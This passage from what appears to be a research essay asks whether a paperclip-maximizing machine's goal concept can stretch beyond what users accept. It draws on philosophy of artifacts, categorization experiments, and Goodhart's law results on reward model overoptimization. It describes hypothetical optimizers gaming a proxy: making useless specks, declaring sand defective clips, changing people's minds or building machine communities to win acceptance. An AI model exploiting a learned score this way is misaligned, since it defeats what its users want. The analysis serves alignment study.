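| Clip-shaped speck | Fails: no human makers had such a concept | No: the machine intends no use for it | Disputable: it resembles a clip in shape only | No |
| New device that holds paper | Depends on how much of the concept is about holding paper | It has the right function, but so does a staple | Yes, if the designer set out to make a paperclip | Yes, once users accept it |
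| Ordinary clip made after all paper is gone | Same as for the unused clip | No: the machine intends no use for it | Same as for the unused clip | Yes, if anyone is left to accept it |

Theories of function differ over a clip made after the paper has gone, but the case raises almost no new difficulty for theories based on the maker's intention. The disappearance of paper doesn't change that intention unless the maker knows about it. A human who knew that no paper was left could hardly intend a clip to be used on paper, so on Baker's view it would be doubtful whether even a human-made clip was a paperclip.

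These verdicts would affect the machine only if its designers built $C$ from one of these theories. The machine would then have a reason to produce suitable intentions with as few resources as possible. It might set up one subordinate agent with an old-fashioned concept of a paperclip and let that agent run every factory. Koslicki points out, in discussing mass production, that a baker can make twelve cookies with a single intention. A single intention might likewise cover a trillion clips, so the requirement would affect what the clips are like but do little to limit their number.

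### A concept that changes one feature at a time

Thomasson asks only for a large match so that a kind's concept can drift as designs improve. A simple model shows how far it can go. Suppose the concept of a paperclip has ten features, and each new generation of makers drops the oldest feature and adds a new one. If we number the generations from 0, then generations $i$ and $j$ share this many features:

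$$\max(0,\; 10-|i-j|)$$

Neighbouring generations share nine of ten features. Generations 0 and 5 share five, and generations 0 and 10 share none. Yet every generation after the first largely matches "some group of prior makers", namely the generation just before it.

So the condition doesn't rule out the chain, but it doesn't follow that generation 10 is making paperclips, because for loose kinds meeting the condition is not enough. The earlier group must also have been makers *of paperclips*, so a match with generation 9 helps generation 10 only if we have already decided that generation 9 made paperclips. Thomasson deliberately leaves such cases open. Computers, for example, developed gradually out of adding machines, and both women's underwear and a style of knee-length trousers developed out of the men's knickerbockers of the 1850s. Thomasson calls where one kind ends and another begins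 "a relatively boring issue", because people draw the line in different places to suit their interests. That is reasonable for someone who wants to describe how we talk, but with an optimizer, where the line falls determines what the steel is used for.

The word "largely" also appears twice, which makes the condition looser. Suppose that it means at least seven features out of ten each time. A maker's concept may then keep seven of the old features and add three new ones. The finished object may have all three new features and only four of the old ones, so after one generation it can lack most of the features that previous makers thought relevant. Thomasson mentions this danger, without numbers, and says it would be doubtful whether such an object belonged to the kind.

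Human concepts probably don't drift as steadily as the model assumes. If each generation dropped one of its current features at random, an average of about three and a half of the original ten would remain after ten generations, and the average would take 22 generations to fall below one. An optimizer that could choose its revisions would not drop features at random, because it would do best to drop whichever one used the most resources per clip. It could also revise its concept many times a day, with its previous version serving as the group of earlier makers, while human makers may need decades to revise a design.

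One remedy is to require every later concept to match that of the people who made paperclips when the request was given. If nine out of ten features had to match, no later concept could differ from theirs by more than one feature. But this would also rule out developments that people welcome, since by that standard a plastic hotel card probably wouldn't be a key.

### Making paperclips by declaration

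Many philosophers who base artifacts on intentions accept that we can make an artifact without changing the material, and that artifacts can be defective. A piece of driftwood, for example, can become a wine rack if someone takes it home and uses it as one. Koslicki argues that accepting both claims is dangerous. Someone might decide that a pen is a thermometer and, when it failed to show the temperature, call it a broken thermometer. An optimizer could do the same on a far larger scale by declaring every grain of sand on earth a defective paperclip.

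Juvshik's account of appropriation, which means adopting an existing object as an artifact, provides part of an answer. For the driftwood to become a wine rack, someone has to not only think of it as one but also move it to the kitchen and use it as one, intending that use to last. Often other people have to go along with it. The object must also be physically able to do the job reasonably well, so nobody can turn a tree branch into a combustion engine this way. Evnine similarly denies that someone who shapes a lump of butter has made an aeroplane, however convinced they are, but allows that a shoe with spikes inside is still a shoe, because it resembles other shoes, many of which people can wear.

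These replies answer the case of the grains of sand, but they are less effective against the speck, which does resemble ordinary paperclips in shape. Evnine's comparison with the spiked shoe doesn't settle whether being 1.5 million times too small matters more than having spikes. Koslicki still thinks it is unclear how these theories can give a principled test for when an act of creation has succeeded.

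Appropriation also explains artifacts that seem to have been made by accident. Spencer Silver was trying to develop a strong adhesive and produced a weak one. About ten years later, Art Fry thought of putting it on the back of pieces of paper, which led to the Post-it note. In an invented case, a woman called Sophie knocks over some wood and glue, which happen to land in the form of a sturdy chair, and she takes it indoors to sit on. Juvshik argues that both cases involve an intention, but it comes later than usual, when Fry and Sophie decide what to do with the material.

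Dominic Lopes suggests instead that people can make a thing by failing to make something else, as when someone bakes a loaf so hard that it is a doorstop. Juvshik replies, I think rightly, that most failed loaves never become doorstops. Likewise, if a machine searching for something else found a new way to hold paper together, its discovery would become a paperclip only when somebody adopted it as one.

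### Concepts with an extra clause

Solís argues that intention-based theories let makers create far too many kinds. This criticism builds on an objection Evnine raised against Thomasson. We can define a "not-thair" as something that exists whenever a person ignores material that could have become a chair. If an object exists whenever the conditions in a concept are met, the world is full of not-thairs. Evnine thinks an account based on creative acts avoids this problem, because ignoring some wood isn't creative work. Solís replies that an omission can be an action, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on the bus.

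The problem remains even when the maker has to do real work. A "not-chair" is an object whose function is to be unsuitable for sitting. A carpenter who sets out to build one, and builds something nobody can sit on, has made a not-chair on both Baker's and Evnine's theories. Solís considers this unacceptable, partly because Baker and Evnine want to stay close to common sense, and partly because negative properties seem unfit to be a thing's essence. The example seems less absurd to me than Solís makes it sound. Builders put metal studs on ledges so that people won't sit there, and we easily understand what the studs are for.

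A more useful example from Solís is the "chairOR", whose function is to serve as a chair or as something else, such as a computer. The maker happens to produce one that looks and works exactly like a chair. Under the intention-based theories, it would belong to a different kind from ordinary chairs, although nobody could discover this by examining it. Solís takes this as a reason to reject the theories.

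A learned goal concept could easily have the same structure. Imagine a machine whose concept is "a wire loop that holds paper, or any wire loop less than a micrometre long". As long as ordinary clips were the easiest thing for it to make, it would make excellent ones, and inspecting them would not reveal the second half of the concept. Its output would change only when it learned to make tiny loops easily. So it can be important to distinguish makers whose products are identical, because their intentions determine what they will make next. It doesn't follow that the clips they have already made belong to different kinds. Solís has the more natural view of the clips on the desk, which are paperclips whatever else the machine would have accepted.

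### Users, amulets and acceptance

Sometimes the users of a thing seem to know better than its maker what it is. Koslicki gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who by one account invented the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing. If the inventor's intention determined what a thing is, every telephone would be a kind of hearing aid. Evnine answers that when a community deliberately uses an object in a new way and the practice takes hold, the users become the authors of a new kind, so authors still decide what a thing is.

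In another of Koslicki's cases, somebody invents an amulet to ward off evil spirits and it becomes popular, but there are no evil spirits, so makers and users are both mistaken. Koslicki suggests that the amulets might really be jewellery, and that we should pay more attention to what objects can do, or could do if somebody repaired them. By this standard, a bent paperclip would still be a paperclip, because we can bend it back, but a speck would not be one, because making it grip would mean adding so much steel that the result would surely be a new object. Koslicki admits that a theory based on capacities still has to explain which of a thing's capacities determine its kind, since a screwdriver can also serve as a weapon.

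Solís mentions capacities as one solution and the shared intentions or recognition of a community as another. Juvshik's *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* develops an account of the second sort, in which an artifact can depend on its maker's intention, on the acceptance of a social group, or, most often, on both. Two of the paper's examples come from Marcel Scheele. The Pieterskerk, a Gothic church in Leiden, became an event hall through a transfer of ownership and new contracts, and the only change to the building was the removal of the pews. The figure-eight is a climbing device that its makers designed for abseiling, but it also became a belaying device (one that protects a climbing partner) because so many climbers used it as one.

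Acceptance would protect users better than a maker's intention does, because office workers would not accept a vat of specks as paperclips. A cautious designer would make both part of $C$, since a rule that either one could satisfy would let in everything that each lets in. The designer would also have to specify the group, since an optimizer might otherwise create a large community of machines that accept specks. Even with a fixed group of people, changing their minds might be easier for the optimizer than making good clips. And people can't yet have accepted or rejected an object they haven't seen, so for new objects the rule would have to refer to what people *would* accept. That question may not have a single answer. Some climbers consider belaying with a figure-eight unacceptably risky, because the device can put enough force on the lock of a carabiner to break it, while others think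 the risk is well within reason. According to *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, most climbers don't care about the argument and just do what other climbers do.

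## How people sort artifacts, and whether there is one boundary to keep

Experiments can partly answer whether office workers would accept an unfamiliar object as a paperclip, and psychologists have run experiments of this sort since the 1980s. In *Artifacts are not ascribed essences, nor are they treated as belonging to kinds* (2003), Steven Sloman and Barbara Malt considered three explanations of how people sort artifacts. The first is that people go by the function the maker intended, and the second is that they go by the kind of thing the maker meant it to be. The third, minimalism, is that people reason from their beliefs about causal laws, without relying on essences. Sloman and Malt criticized all three for assuming that people treat artifacts as members of stable kinds. In their view, how people group artifacts depends on the task they are doing. If they are right, paperclip users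 may not share one boundary for what counts as a paperclip, which makes it harder to say when a machine's concept has stretched past it.

### Rubber sweaters and boats without passengers

Malt and Johnson had tested the importance of function much earlier, in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989). They began with 28 everyday artifact names and used pretests to narrow them to 12 that people could reliably recognize both from a statement of the object's function and from a list of its typical physical features.

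In their first experiment, Malt and Johnson kept each object's function but replaced its physical features with odd ones that could still serve it. The odd sweater, for example, was a rubber garment with buckles across the back and gloves at the ends of the sleeves, worn over a shirt for warmth. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 for "can't decide". Ordinary descriptions averaged 6.58 and odd ones 4.35. Five of the 12 odd objects scored below the midpoint, so the right function was not always enough. Malt and Johnson suspected that several of the seven that scored above it did so only because their features were not odd enough.

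The second experiment did the reverse. Fifty-six people read about objects with normal features, and the researchers varied the function. The boat always had a wedge shape, wooden sides, a sail and an anchor. Descriptions with the usual function averaged 6.54. The others scored as follows:

| Change of function | What the boat is for | Mean rating, all 12 categories | Categories above the midpoint |
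|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Holding dangerous criminals offshore | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Bizarre | Sheltering and moving sea animals on their way back to the wild | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Usual function ruled out | Collecting marine samples, with no people allowed on board | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Malt and Johnson conclude that the usual function is neither sufficient nor necessary. The case against sufficiency looks stronger to me than the case against necessity. A mean of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide", and it could mean that everyone was unsure or that the group was split between firm yeses and firm noes. The boat that carries no passengers still floats and carries equipment, so a defender of function could say that its function is only slightly unusual. Malt and Johnson reply that if the function of a boat is to keep any sort of object above water, then rafts and life preservers have it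 too, so it no longer distinguishes boats from other things.

Two of the four test objects resemble these descriptions. The new device that holds paper is like the rubber sweater, with the right function and the wrong features. The speck is like the boat without passengers, except that it is also the wrong size. The experiments included no paperclips, so they can't settle how people would classify either object, but they suggest that people would disagree or hesitate about the device.

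Earlier studies by Malt, which the 1989 paper summarizes, found that people were more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about a hard-to-classify artifact than about a hard-to-classify natural object. A lamp is only marginally a piece of furniture, whereas a penguin is fully a bird, even though it is an untypical one. People seem to accept that there may be no right answer for borderline artifacts like the lamp.

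### The reply from intention

Lance Rips found in 1986 that people tend to call a thing a lampshade if its maker produced it as one, even if it looks like an umbrella. This fits the view that people care about origins, which *The Essence of Artifacts* (Kelemen and Carey, 2007) defends. It argues that people treat an artifact's original intended function as its essence, because the content of their concepts depends mostly on their causal explanations. Paul Bloom explains the sweater experiment in a related way. He argues that an object's appearance is evidence of what its maker was trying to make. Somebody who wanted to make a sweater would be unlikely to choose rubber and buckles, so people doubt that the thing is a sweater, whatever it does.

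Bloom's reply makes the data much less damaging to theories based on intention, but it also makes those theories hard to test, since almost any effect of shape can be explained as an effect of inferred intention. The reply works less well when people know the maker's intention and still hesitate. *Artifact Concept Pluralism* (Güngör 2023) cites later work by Malt and Sloman in which form, function and intended category all influenced how people sorted artifacts, but none was decisive alone.

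Newer studies also count against a single essence. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) report that people use different information to judge what an object is for than to judge what category it belongs to, both in childhood and later in development. In *The Folk Concept of Art* (2024), Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people sometimes call an object art even if it was created unintentionally, or if they don't consider its creator an artist. They tested only three features, and art is an unusual artifact, so the result may not apply to everyday artifacts such as office supplies.

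Stretching depends on what users would accept, so undergraduates' ratings are relevant evidence about it, even if Lynne Rudder Baker is right about artifacts such as telephones. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, she holds that being a telephone is a property some things really have, even though it isn't independent of our concepts. A philosopher who agrees could object that all these experiments are about words, since the ratings would not settle which things have that property.

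### How the paperclip got its shape

The paperclip's history shows how far a kind can change under ordinary human design. Henry Petroski tells it in *The Evolution of Useful Things* (1992). For much of the nineteenth century, clerks fastened papers with straight pins, which left holes and rusted. In 1867 Samuel Fay patented a bent-wire fastener in the United States, mainly for attaching tickets to cloth, though he noted in the patent that it could also hold papers. Ten years later, Erlman Wright patented a wire clip specifically for papers. The familiar double-loop clip, called the Gem, seems never to have been patented, but it appears in William Middlebrook's 1899 patent for a machine to make clips.

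Cornelius Brosnan patented a rival clip, the Konaclip, in 1900. Johan Vaaler, a Norwegian, patented one in 1901 that lacked the Gem's last inner turn and was harder to use. Norwegians later put up a paperclip almost seven metres high in Vaaler's honour, but it has the shape of a Gem. In 1934 Henry Lankenau patented a version with straighter, more pointed loops. Petroski explains this variety by arguing that designers respond to the faults of existing things. Clips slipped off, tangled in the box or tore the page, and each inventor tried to remove a fault that bothered users.

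A machine that learned to recognize paper clips by shape from the clips of 1900 might have excluded some later designs that people were happy to buy, and one that learned from the clips on today's desks might exclude Wright's. The job of holding paper changed much less. The Gem isn't a case of stretching, because people who wanted something better than a pin had every reason to accept it. Each new design also had to please buyers who used it. An optimizer could make changes as large as Lankenau's or Brosnan's without that check, and the size of a change wouldn't show whether it had passed one.

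### Boundaries without a sharp edge

The category of artifacts also has blurred edges. In an essay on seedless grapes, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that a continuum runs from natural things to made ones, with domesticated plants and animals in between, and that "artifact" is therefore a poor category for theory. Beth Preston agrees that there is no sharp line but still studies the subject, preferring the broader term "material culture", which doesn't require such a line. A paperclip is clearly a made thing, so Sperber's continuum hardly affects it, but a similar continuum runs from paperclips to things that aren't paperclips.

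Size gives the simplest example. If we repeatedly halve a three-centimetre paperclip in every dimension, the twenty-first halving leaves it less than 20 nanometres long. Most people would reject the result as a paperclip, but hardly anyone would say that one particular halving turned it into something else. Each halving also lets the same steel make eight times as many clips. Suppose one user sets the minimum length at 1.5 centimetres and another at 3.75 millimetres, which is two halvings smaller. Neither is mistaken, and the difference doesn't matter in an office, but a machine built to make as many clips as possible can make 64 times as many from the same steel if it adopts the second minimum.

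One response is to treat an artifact kind as a homeostatic property cluster, an idea that Richard Boyd developed for natural kinds. Members share many properties because a mechanism keeps those properties together, but no single property is essential, and the cluster can gain or lose properties over time. For paperclips, the mechanism might be the history of people copying clips that worked. This view allows broken clips to count as paperclips and exhibition chairs to count as chairs, but it gives no criteria for membership. Güngör also objects that if freak accidents of nature produced enough villages, it is unclear why the cluster for "village" should not come to include them.

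### More than one correct grouping

Güngör's alternative is pluralism about artifact concepts, on which there are several correct ways to sort the same objects into kinds. The model is biology. Some biologists group organisms into species by visible form, others by whether they can breed together, and others by ancestry. Each method has gaps; for instance, the breeding test leaves out organisms that reproduce asexually. Güngör proposes four artifact concepts:

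- The morphological concept groups things by similarity of form, as archaeologists often do.
- The purely intentional concept groups them by the kind their makers meant them to belong to, which suits artworks.
- The intentionalist functional concept groups them by the job their makers gave them, which suits engineering and much everyday talk.
- The residual concept covers by-products such as sawdust and woodchips.

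The argument for having several definitions is that any single one leaves out things that some discipline counts as artifacts. On Juvshik's account of appropriation, for example, a footpath that nobody meant to make becomes an artifact only when somebody adopts it. Güngör replies that archaeologists would not accept that a thousand-year-old path came into existence when they recognized it as one. *Artefacts and Family Resemblance* takes a related approach, sorting things by which stages of an artifact's life they have been through, such as design, production, use and disposal. This gives 21 basic patterns, which the paper uses to compare six existing definitions of an artifact. A clip that nobody ever uses fits the pattern of things that people design and produce but never use, service or throw away.

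Critics of pluralism say that it describes only different uses of a word. Güngör answers that sawdust and aeroplanes differ in how they come about, so the concepts track more than usage. Koslicki objects that we sort artifacts for practical purposes, not to explain them. This objection is harder to dismiss for paperclips, which few people study. But practical purposes differ too, so someone restocking an office and someone collecting old stationery could reasonably sort the same box of fasteners differently.

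Güngör's pluralism admits only concepts that people already use in some practice, and it requires artifacts to depend on minds, which excludes a village that arose by pure chance. The second requirement is in tension with one of Güngör's own examples, a naturally arrowhead-shaped stone that a hunter finds and that archaeologists may still count under the morphological concept. Presumably the hunter links the stone to human culture by picking it up. The first requirement is more useful here, because a machine that groups 20-nanometre specks with office clips may satisfy the literal wording of a rule about shape, but it isn't following any practice of people who use paperclips.

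### The verdicts side by side

The table combines the theories of function and intention. As before, a machine that optimizes only for the count makes every object except the new device, which a human designer invented. The other assumptions are that the unused clip lies in an office drawer, that people outlive the paper, and that the designer has explained how to use the device but few people have seen the device itself. "Open" means that the case is disputed under the theory or depends on some further fact, such as exactly what the maker had in mind.

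| What makes it a paperclip | Unused clip | Speck | New device | Clip after paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper function, direct or derived | Yes | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Membership of a copied kind | Yes | No | No | Open |
| Causal role | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Preston's two sorts of function | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Use plan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intended disposition | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
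| Match with earlier makers' concept | Open | No | Open | Open |
| Use the maker intends | No | No | Open | No |
| Intention to make a paperclip | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Community acceptance | Yes | No | Open | Yes |

The speck fails under seven of the ten theories and doesn't clearly qualify under any. This agreement is surprising because the philosophers disagree about most other things. Under the other three theories, the answer is unclear because of the speck's ancestry or the machine's intentions, which an office worker looking at the vat would probably not ask about.

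The theories classify the unused clip differently only because a machine made it. If an ordinary human manufacturer had made it, it would meet the conditions of all ten, although Thomasson gives only a necessary condition. Changing the maker mostly makes no difference in theories based on function, but in theories based on intention it can change how a physically identical clip is classified.

The two remaining objects are the hardest to classify. Four theories accept the new device, one rejects it, and five leave it open. Three theories accept the clip made after the paper has gone, and three reject it. The split over this clip depends not only on whether a theory emphasizes function or intention, but also on whether it gives most weight to a thing's past, its physical make-up or its present circumstances. More facts about the clip would not settle which of these matters most.

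### When stretching is a choice

Suppose that users hold several boundaries, $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_k$, each of which is the set of things it counts as paperclips. Some may belong to different people, and one person may use different ones for different tasks. Then the objects fall into three groups:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clear members} &= B_1\cap B_2\cap\dots\cap B_k\\
\text{contested} &= (B_1\cup\dots\cup B_k)\setminus(B_1\cap\dots\cap B_k)\\
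\text{clear non-members} &= \text{everything outside } B_1\cup\dots\cup B_k
\end{aligned}
$$

A machine's concept of a paperclip has stretched in the full sense when it includes an object that no user would accept as a paperclip. If users disagree about the object, including it matches a boundary that some of them already hold. A machine that makes the new device, for example, follows the boundary held by people who care about function. The stationery collector who complains prefers a different boundary, but the complaint doesn't show that the machine made an error.

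Such choices still matter because a machine that maximizes a count will, left to itself, use whichever boundary gives the most paperclips for the least steel, and its users may care very much which boundary it uses. Asking users for their rules isn't enough either. Someone who defines a paperclip by the shape of Clippy would probably withdraw the rule on seeing a vat of Clippy-shaped specks. The rule was a rough summary of that person's boundary, so a speck doesn't become a contested case just because the rule covers it.

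Users could try to settle the contested cases in advance by agreeing on a rule. *Money on My Mind* (2025), a study of how people classify money, describes how such rules confer a status. If a football team accepts that its most experienced player is the captain, whoever fits that description is captain without any further decision. An office could similarly agree that any device that holds ten sheets and comes off without tearing them is a paperclip. People who agreed to this rule would be accepting the new device before anyone had seen it, along with many other unseen things, without knowing what they were.

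## Why hard search finds the cases a learned concept gets wrong

People who agree on a rule for what counts as a paperclip accept many objects they have never seen. A detector that learns its rule from photographs does the same, but nobody chose that rule or can easily read it. Suppose engineers label 10,000 photographs "paperclip" or "not a paperclip", train a detector on them, and let an optimizer search for whatever scores highest. The detector may be right about almost every object that has ever been on a desk. Its mistakes will mostly involve things nobody has made, and searching for high scores is a good way to find those mistakes.

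### Many rules fit the same clips

Suppose every clip in the photographs is between two and five centimetres long and can grip paper, and the other photographs show pens, staples and erasers. At least four rules fit all the labels:

- wire bent into loops;
- wire bent into loops, two to five centimetres long;
- wire bent into loops that grip paper;
- shiny curves on a pale background.

The first rule accepts the clip-shaped speck, the second and third reject it, and the fourth gives a result that depends on how somebody photographs it. The examples underdetermine the rule, as in the tennis case. More photographs help only if the rules classify them differently, and another million pictures of office clips would include nothing 20 nanometres long.

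Training can easily favour the wrong rule. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs. The model came to associate foliage with insects, and could fail when an insect appeared on an unusual background. Neural networks tend to pick up simple features that happen to accompany the right answer, and the paper argues that far more rules fit a finite sample than are correct beyond it. Perfect labels would not solve this. The network may be unable to express the users' concept at all, the sample may differ from later inputs, and training may stop before it finds the best available rule. A learning algorithm could instead look for a conservative concept, the narrowest simple rule that fits the sample, but ordinary training isn't designed to do this.

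A rule about foliage works well enough in a meadow. Underdetermination becomes a problem when something starts to choose the cases.

### One bad design in a thousand

Suppose one possible design in 1,000 fools the detector and outscores every honest design. Best-of-$n$ selection among random designs then picks a bad one whenever the $n$ candidates include at least one, and the probability of that is

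$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

| Designs compared | Probability that the winner is a bad design |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The detector is the same in each row and misjudges only 0.1% of designs. A tester who examined 100 random designs by hand would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors. An optimizer that compared 10,000 designs would almost certainly choose one that the detector misjudges. If better training made these designs 1,000 times rarer, a search of 10,000 would pick one only about 1% of the time, but a search of a million would pick one about 63% of the time. An optimizer that adjusts its designs to raise the score, instead of drawing them at random, may need far fewer attempts.

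The example assumes that bad designs outscore all genuine ones. If they scored about the same as the others, the winner would be bad only about one time in 1,000, however long the search. So the detector's overall error rate matters less than how common its errors are among the highest-scoring designs. If a machine maximizes the number of objects the detector accepts, a bad design can win without a high score by using less material. Specks use so little steel that the detector only has to accept them.

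### How much of a measured gain is real

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with a simple model:

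$$M = G + \xi$$

For paperclips, $G$ is how good a design is by the users' standards, $M$ is the detector's score and $\xi$ is the detector's error. The optimizer selects designs using only $M$. The question is how $G$ changes as the optimizer requires higher values of $M$.

If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected true score of a design that scores $m$ is

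$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\;m$$

The measured score is the sum of the true score and an error. If the two have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any measured gain on average, so a design that measures six points above average is, on average, three points better. If the error has four times the variance of the true score, only a fifth of the gain is real. The true score still rises with the measured one, so more search still produces better clips.

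The score becomes less informative among the highest-scoring designs. In the equal-variance case, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ is 0.71 over all designs but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Those designs have similar scores, so the small differences between them mostly reflect error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this "benign" because the correlation goes to zero while $G$ keeps increasing.

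They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the two have covariance $c$, the real share of a gain becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2c}$$

This share is negative only if $c$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(G)$. In that case better designs already tended to score lower before anyone searched, and even a careless tester would probably notice. So with normal distributions, if higher scores tend to indicate better designs in the ordinary range, they still do at the top.

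### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Incomes are a familiar example, while adult heights have a light tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the benefit of selection. They assume that the goal and the error are independent, and add three conditions:

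- $G$ has a finite average.
- $\xi$ is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high value. A huge total then usually comes from one huge error, not from two fairly large ones.
- The tail of $G$ is sufficiently lighter than that of $\xi$. Formally, for some $p>1$, the ratio $t^p\,P(G>t)/P(\xi>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

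Under these conditions, the average true score of designs with $M\ge t$ approaches the average over all designs as $t$ rises. The designs with the very highest $M$ are therefore, on average, about as good as designs picked at random.

For example, suppose the probability that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x\ge 1$. To reach a score of $t$, a design with true score $g$ needs an error of at least $t-g$. A design with a true score of 2 is about twice as likely as one with a true score of 0 to reach 10, but only 6% more likely to reach 100 and 0.6% more likely to reach 1,000. With these errors, passing a high threshold is therefore almost no evidence of quality. With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the better design is about 80 million times as likely to reach 10, and its advantage keeps growing as the threshold rises. The third condition deals with the remaining possibility,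 that a design reaches $t$ because its true score is extraordinarily high.

Heavy tails in the error do not by themselves eliminate the real gain. If $G$ and $\xi$ have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still applies and half of the gain is real. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the measured score $M$ and the goal $G$ approaches 1 among the top scores. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true score grows without limit as the threshold rises if $G$ has no upper limit and the error is independent of $G$, with a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential.

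For a yes-or-no concept, whether "no better than random" is harmless or disastrous depends on what share of the candidates fit the concept. Let $G$ be 1 for a paperclip and 0 for anything else. The result then means that the share of real paperclips among the top scorers falls to their share among all candidates. If the candidates come from a paperclip factory where 98% are good, about 98% of the top scorers will be real paperclips. If the candidates are all the shapes a machine could give a gram of steel, almost none will be.

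Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two robots. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images. In their model nearly all outcomes are worth almost nothing, so strong optimization of an uninformative score almost always leads to a nearly worthless outcome. They prove that, under their conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed score for outcomes will do catastrophically badly unless the score contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so 10,000 labelled photographs supply at most 10,000 bits about the users' concept. The premise that nearly all outcomes are worth almost nothing seems right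 for paperclips, since most ways of arranging steel do not make a paperclip.

### When the true score falls

Selection can also do worse than nothing. Suppose that $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and the probability density of an error of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-5}$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the average score of designs that pass a high threshold $m$ and have true score $g$. For these errors it is

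$$m+\frac{m-g}{3}$$

With a threshold of 10, worthless designs that pass score 13.3 on average, and perfect ones score 13.0. A worthless design needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the designs that pass, a higher score therefore suggests a slightly worse clip. With exponential errors, the distribution of the excess is the same whatever error is needed, so past a certain point the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero.

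In simulations of the power-law case, the average true score first rises with the threshold and then drops sharply towards its starting value. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be harmful if the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.99. The correlation would have to be about 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely.

The true score can fall below its starting value if the size of the error depends on $G$. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which $G$ is never negative and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where $G$ is close to zero. In one version, the average true score of designs above a high threshold $m$ is about $1/m^2$, or roughly 0.01 at a threshold of 10. Something similar could happen with paperclips. A design that doesn't have to hold paper can take any shape, including shapes that score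 higher on the detector than any working clip does.

In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, $G$ falls without limit. The error in this case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so ordinary checks of bias and noise would not reveal a problem. Only the tail of the error distribution varies with quality, and it is heaviest for the worst designs.

The table summarizes the main cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the top scores, while Majka and El-Mhamdi, in a later paper, use it to mean that $G$ goes to its minimum. They call an effect weak if $G$ stays below some limit short of its maximum.

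| True score | Error | Does the error depend on the true score? | Average true score as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, same variance | No | Rises, at half the rate of the measured score |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | No | Levels off |
| Finite average, much lighter tail than the error | Subexponential | No | Returns to the average of all designs |
| Exponential | Power law | Yes: largest where the true score is low | Falls to zero, its minimum |
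| Never positive | Power law | Yes: heaviest tail where the true score is lowest | Falls without limit |

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. This mechanism accounts for the lost half of the gain in the normal case. *Embedded Agency* considers it the easiest to beat, because we can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how much to discount a high score. But the discount changes which design we choose only when some designs have less reliable scores than others. If the errors vary equally for all designs, it only lowers our expectations.

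In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary paperclips, stiffer wire grips better. A detector that learned this might give its highest score to wire so stiff that nobody could open the clip. This resembles extrapolating beyond known data rather than interpolating within it, and such failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. Optimized pictures in which an object scores well but looks distorted may be an example.

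Engineers can often tell random error from bad extrapolation by measuring again. If a design won because of a lucky reflection, a second photograph from another angle will usually lower its score. But if the detector has extrapolated badly, the speck will score just as well in every photograph. Averaging many measurements therefore protects well against random error but hardly at all against a rule that is wrong about an unfamiliar kind of object.

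The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In causal Goodhart, an optimizer changes something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't bring it about. If good paperclips tend to come in branded boxes, a detector may learn to look for the box, but printing more boxes won't improve the clips. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure, for example by holding a photograph of a paperclip in front of the camera.

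### Measurements with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these effects in language models of the GPT-3 generation. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the humans and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, selected answers by proxy score, and then checked the selected answers with the gold model. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score followed the curve

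$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

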